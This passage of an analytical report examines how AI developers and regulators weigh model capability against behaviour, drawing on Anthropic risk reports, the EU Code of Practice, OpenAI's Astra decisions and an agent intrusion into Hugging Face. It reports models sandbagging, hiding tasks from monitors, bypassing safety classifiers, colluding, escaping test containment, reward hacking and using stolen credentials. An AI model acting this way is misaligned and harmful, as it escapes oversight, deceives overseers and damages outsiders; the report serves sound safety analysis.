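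The report examines six ways a model could cause later harm, including sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, tampering with the training data of future models, and copying its own weights to an outside computer. For each one, Anthropic lists factors that reduce the risk, and in the report's summary it rates the strength of every factor as either "moderate" or "weak".

Several moderate protections can together make the risk very low if they fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model attempts serious sabotage, and safeguards fail against 1% of attempts. If the two are independent, the chance of successful sabotage is 0.01%. But a model that intends sabotage and still passes its alignment tests is probably good at hiding its intentions, so it may also be good at evading monitoring. If safeguards fail against half of such a model's attempts, the chance of successful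 sabotage is 0.5%, 50 times as high.

Anthropic therefore relies on evidence that Mythos Preview cannot conceal its behaviour well. The model sometimes completed a hidden side task undetected while reasoning at length, which no earlier Anthropic model had done, but its success rate remained low. It also did not reliably keep a password secret over long conversations. Anthropic was moderately confident that its monitoring would detect the actions that most routes to harm require.

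Some of this evidence has weaknesses. In one test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers and submitted one with a lower score to look less suspicious. A technical error had also allowed the model's private reasoning to influence its rewards in 8% of training episodes, which may have made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Anthropic also checked whether the model behaved well only because it recognised tests, by suppressing internal activity associated with that recognition. The model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This supports Anthropic's estimate of the model's behaviour, but it had no direct evidence that the method would expose misalignment that appears only when a model believes a situation is real.

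The report concludes that protections must improve faster as capability grows, because Anthropic would probably judge a much more capable model with the same tendencies as Mythos Preview to be riskier. This also follows from the formula. In the first version of the report, Anthropic said it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it limited this claim to the kinds of alignment failure it had already found in Mythos Preview.

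### Later verdicts

Anthropic has since given verdicts on several other models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers a smaller model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also repeats the verdict on Claude Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. *Claude Opus 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the verdict on Opus 5. The most recent verdict in the table is in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

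| Model | Released in 2026 | Anthropic's verdict on alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | February | "Very low but not negligible" |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | April | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| **Claude Fable 5** | June | Very low |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | June | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| **Claude Opus 5** | July | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
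| **Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1** | September | Low |

The risk can rise for several models in a row and still fall within a category such as "very low". Anthropic had already used "very low" for Opus 4.6, so the later verdicts show that the risk rose but not by how much.

Anthropic published a new risk report in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, as well as Mythos 5's actions in the AISI exercise. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards for these tests.

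According to The Next Web, Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported a verdict of "very low" and that it had raised the verdict to reflect uncertainty. The incidents were evidence that earlier assessments might have missed something, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it attributes the change to uncertainty, "not new evidence".

Greater uncertainty can also raise the expected risk when the most likely estimate stays the same. Imagine that a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 but sees a 5% chance that its tests missed a serious problem, in which case the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The expected risk is

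0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000,

or about 6 in 100,000. If new incidents raise the chance of a missed problem from 5% to 10%, the expected risk rises to about 11 in 100,000.

The card for Mythos 5.1 again gives a higher risk verdict to a model that behaved better than its predecessor. In Anthropic's automated tests, it misbehaved less than Mythos 5, though slightly more than Opus 5. Its cybersecurity skills were the strongest overall of any model Anthropic had released. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which would weaken one of the main arguments that the risk is low.

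During internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These acts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This upper limit is not directly comparable with the 0.0002% for Mythos Preview, which covers only dishonesty and concealment.

Outside commentators can examine Anthropic's reasoning but have to trust much of its evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calls the August report a moderately positive surprise because it disclosed so many problems, provided that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst ones. In his post on Opus 5, he also questions how much the model's failures in research experiments reveal about its abilities. He argues that a competent user would not let it sit idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study. This objection matters more for estimates of misuse, where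 a skilled person can correct the model, than for estimates of what a misaligned model could do alone.

### Rare events and unrecorded harm

Average harm is hard to estimate when a few events cause most of it. Suppose 999 in 1,000 unintended acts do 1 unit of harm each and the remaining one does a million. The average is about 1,001 units. But a developer who has seen only 36 such acts has a 96% chance of having seen none of the very harmful kind, in which case they would estimate the average at 1. A few dozen incidents with Mythos Preview therefore give little information about the worst thing it might do.

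The incidents a developer sees in testing may also differ from those that matter most. When Anthropic first gave staff access to early versions of Mythos Preview, it did not know how serious the model's reckless acts could be. Its automated tests could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers where these acts occurred. More runs of the same tests would only have given a more precise rate of incidents in other situations.

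The formula also assumes that total harm is the sum of the harm from separate acts. Anthropic points out that a model with the same misaligned goal in many situations could do something in one session that makes a more harmful act possible in another. Two models that misbehave at the same rate could therefore pose very different risks, depending on whether their earlier acts enable more harmful ones.

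Some harms are hard to quantify. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" as the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to control them, but they acknowledge that neither has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is only conceptual shorthand. A similar problem arises when adding the harm from a leaked file to the harm from a slightly higher chance of AI takeover. A Redwood Research author avoids this by asking what chance of takeover would be as bad as the leak, but people could reasonably disagree about the answer.

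An estimate of risk may also leave out harm that nobody notices. A model could undermine safety research by writing inefficient code, pursuing unpromising ideas or making mistakes that look innocent. Anthropic thought such sabotage by Mythos Preview was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to build a particular safeguard correctly. A delay of that size could matter a great deal if a dangerous model arrived before the safeguard was ready. But staff might think the project was just harder than expected, and record neither an unintended act nor any harm.

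## How laws, company policies and incident reports use the distinction

Regulators and companies rarely have good figures for how often a model misbehaves or how much harm it could do, but they still have to decide what developers must do and when. Their rules usually list capability and behaviour separately and use capability to trigger extra duties.

### Three lists of risk sources

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. These companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they meet the duties, although following it is not conclusive proof. The Code's safety chapter covers *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of such models, for instance risks to public health or fundamental rights.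 It groups possible sources of these risks into three lists.

| List | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | 14 | Offensive hacking, long-term planning, evading human oversight, automating AI research |
| **Propensities** | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, "lawlessness", colluding with other AI systems |
| **Affordances and other sources** | 13 | Access to tools, level of human oversight, number of users, poor infrastructure security |

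"Lawlessness" means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The third list goes well beyond what a model can access and also includes facts about the outside world, such as how many people might want to misuse the model.

A company that signs the Code must consider all three lists when it looks for systemic risks. It must then write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

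When testing for offensive hacking ability, for example, the company's testers must be at least as good at eliciting it as the attackers they are worried about, and must use methods that make sandbagging less likely. If they test for a propensity such as lawlessness, the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation there too, under conditions that match how people are expected to use the model. But it calls for tests of "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which seems to let the company choose among them for a given risk.

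Before releasing the model, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. The report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave, including which instructions should take priority and which topics it should refuse to discuss. The AI Office can use this written description to decide whether a later action was unintended.

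### Entries that fit two lists

Deception appears in two of the lists, once as a capability (the ability to deceive) and once as a propensity (a tendency to use abilities in harmful ways, "e.g. to manipulate or deceive"). The Code's glossary defines deception as a kind of behaviour, which again mixes capability with propensity.

Autonomy is similarly divided. The ability to operate autonomously is a capability, but the degree of autonomy that people allow the model is in the third list. This division is useful because a company can reduce the autonomy it allows without retraining the model.

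Other entries are harder to justify. The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, so a model that keeps miscalculating two sevenths of a number would have a risky propensity even if it can't do the calculation. The third list includes vulnerability to having guardrails removed, although this depends partly on how firmly the model is disposed to refuse.

The overlap does little harm while a company is only looking for risks, since it has to consider every list. It matters more when the company sets thresholds, because the Code treats capabilities and propensities differently there.

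### Where the Code requires capability

Companies that sign the Code divide most systemic risks into tiers and say what safeguards each tier would require. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. Tiers are compulsory for weapons of mass destruction, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Surprisingly, a company could define every tier for loss of control by what the model is able to do, such as copying itself or evading oversight, even though the Code lists misalignment and power-seeking among its possible causes. The company would still consider evidence about the model's behaviour when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, but that evidence would not have to affect the model's tier.

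The Code also lets companies do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must have no *known* difference in propensities that would materially increase the risk. The company therefore has to measure capability, but for propensity it can rely partly on not having found a problem.

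One duty under the Code, protecting a model against theft, depends only on capability. A company is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable model. Stealing the weaker model would presumably give an attacker little new ability, however badly that model behaved.

### Company thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. Both concern what a model can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do, and meeting either is enough. A model meets the first if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

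A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. These safeguards have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, so evidence about the model's behaviour matters when OpenAI judges whether they are sufficient. OpenAI has also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of models like Astra.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses capability thresholds for some dangers, including help with new chemical or biological weapons. For misalignment, the company relies more on risk reports like the one on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company no longer promises to pause development if it lacks both adequate safeguards and a significant lead over its competitors.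 Its response to a danger can therefore depend on other companies' models as well as its own.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses capability levels even for misalignment. One level concerns whether a model is aware enough of its situation, and skilled enough at avoiding oversight, to undermine human control. This fits the company's argument from inability.

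All three companies use a model's capabilities to decide when it becomes a concern. They differ more in how they respond and in how much weight they then give to the model's good behaviour.

### Two decisions about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. It delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards, and on 1 September it designated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that designation.

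The evidence for the designation all concerned ability. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. It did something similar with an operating system. Astra also scored perfectly on a public test of developing attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the training data included material from that test, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test too.

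In the same announcement, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. This helped to justify the release but did not affect the designation. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. However, Astra often attacked outsiders in AISI's simulations.

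OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Capability alone does not explain the decision, since OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, despite its Critical designation.

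Even this decision probably depended partly on capability. Sol attacked the security systems in more than half of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI ran those tests after Sol's public release and without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so they do not show that OpenAI knowingly accepted such behaviour. But a model that strays outside its scope is more dangerous if it can break into well-protected systems, so a developer has good reason to tolerate less straying in a more capable model.

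Public statements can blur the two kinds of reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He did not say that Astra was misaligned, though Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interprets his statement as a sign that it was. The condition he described would also be met if Astra behaved better than earlier models but had become dangerous faster than its behaviour had improved.

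### The case for capability triggers

The best argument for capability triggers is that a success, such as Astra's attack on the browser, is hard to dispute. The EU Code requires measurable tiers, and it is much easier to write a measurable standard for breaking into a browser than for respecting other people's property in every situation.

Capability triggers are also cautious, because they apply whether the harm would come from a criminal, a misaligned model or a mistake. OpenAI was even more cautious in August, when it acted because it could not rule out Critical capability. A trigger that required evidence of bad behaviour might be activated too late, since a model could behave well until it had a real opportunity to do harm.

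A trigger based on capability also gives a company time to prepare. Under the Code, companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. Capability has followed fairly steady trends in recent years, but the evidence on behaviour is so mixed that a similar forecast would be little more than a guess.

The main objection to capability triggers is that a model below the threshold can still do serious harm if it behaves badly. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so neither of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July had that designation. A defender of capability triggers could reply that OpenAI had set the threshold too high or tested the models too late. But a lower threshold would cover many models that behave well, and companies might then treat the extra safeguards as a formality.

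Another objection is that two equally capable models get the same designation even if one attacks bystanders and the other never does. This is reasonable if the designation only calls for a closer look, but if it also requires the same safeguards for both models, the developer has less to gain from improving behaviour.

Measuring a model's capability can itself be dangerous, because testers switch off safeguards and give the model difficult targets. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened during such a test.

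### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it in separate, isolated environments. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service.

Some of the agents discovered they could use this service to leave messages for one another. Others used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet, where they found passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into parts of the company's infrastructure and copy private data.

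Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

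Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

OpenAI's report says that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes, but they thought the program would check how they had obtained the codes. They hoped that Hugging Face held information that would help them fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anybody.

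The second account explains more, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. But there was too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. They say they cannot rule out that Sol misled them.

On either account, the agents were reward hacking. The difference matters for prevention, because removing all the solutions from Hugging Face would not have deterred an agent that was looking for information about the scorer.

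The agents' behaviour meets both conditions of the Codex criterion. They could have reported that they had not solved the task, and their instructions clearly limited them to the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

### Applying a but-for test

Lawyers often treat a factor as a cause of an event if the event would not have happened *but for* that factor. The intrusion had at least three such causes.

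| Factor | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|
| **Skill** | The agents would have looked for a way out but failed to find or use the unknown flaws. |
| **Unsanctioned behaviour** | The agents would have kept to the specified flaw and reported that they could not solve the task. |
| **Weak containment** | The agents might have tampered with the test, but could not have reached Hugging Face. |

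The evidence for the first row is that the attack required several difficult steps, some of which a single agent probably could not have managed. Skill here therefore includes what hundreds of agents could do together, which a test of one agent would miss.

The best evidence for the second row comes from changing models' behaviour while keeping their ability high. Astra is a better hacker than Sol but did not try to attack the security systems in OpenAI's later test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the same instructions and software as the versions its customers use.

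Even a reduction of that size might not have prevented the intrusion. If 20,000 agents each had a 5% chance of trying to get out, about 1,000 would try. Making each attempt 100 times less likely would still leave about 10, and one success might be enough if that agent told the others how. The second row therefore describes the case in which no agent misbehaved, which is a lot to expect of training.

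The third row needs a similar qualification. Agents took over the shared service in late June. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, blocked the flaw the agents had used and put a rebuilt version into use the next day. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by another route. The first flaw was not a but-for cause of the intrusion, because blocking that flaw did not prevent the intrusion. Only containment that closed every route the agents could find would have prevented it.

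### Why the causes have no shares

If removing any one of the three factors would have prevented the intrusion, each is responsible for 100% of the harm in the sense that none of the harm would have occurred without it. The three shares then add up to 300%. Giving each factor a third would bring the total to 100%, but an equal split is only a convention, as it is for changes in a risk estimate that depend on the order in which they are made.

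Anyone dividing up the responsibility also has to choose how many factors to count. The intrusion might not have happened if every task had been possible, if the agents had known that nobody would check how they got the codes, if Hugging Face users had not exposed their passwords, or if OpenAI had acted on earlier warnings. Adding these four factors to an equal split would reduce skill's share from a third to a seventh, even though the agents would be just as skilled.

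It is also hard to say what the research model would have been like with the same skill and better behaviour. OpenAI trained it to keep working on hard problems, which made it more capable, but the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to join the others. Training also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of this kind increased during training, so the same process made the model better at solving problems and more likely to solve them in forbidden ways.

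### What the reports blamed and what changed

OpenAI blamed both alignment and security. In its report, it attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents, and admits that its security controls were too weak for models with these abilities. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* summarises the conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Wijk and colleagues also say that the impossible tasks contributed, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked.

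A slow response was another factor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Around late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but decided they did not need to stop the test. They restarted hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again.

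OpenAI's remedies address all four factors:

| Factor | What OpenAI did or plans to do |
|---|---|
| **Skill** | Shut down the research model and locked away its weights; limited who can use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities |
| **Unsanctioned behaviour** | More training on respecting boundaries; alignment tests for internal models; rules for when to interrupt training |
| **Weak containment** | Less network access; stronger isolation, with two independent layers of network control |
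| **Slow response** | Automatic monitoring of models' reasoning; staff on call day and night, who should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes |

The remedies for skill are the most limited, because OpenAI still wants to build models that are good at security work. Limiting access does not make Astra less skilled. Most remedies therefore have to address the other three factors. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

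OpenAI makes its own but-for claims. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion, and that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. Both claims are plausible, but they are based on tests the company ran afterwards, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them. The second claim also gives little reassurance about future capability tests, because those have to run without some of the safeguards.

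A company that signs the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must later supply an analysis of the causes, covering what the model did, what it had been told to do and which safeguards failed. It does not have to choose a single cause or say how much each factor contributed.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the Hugging Face incident. They could read what the agents had done and thought, but could not test whether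 the same model would still have attacked if given only solvable tasks.
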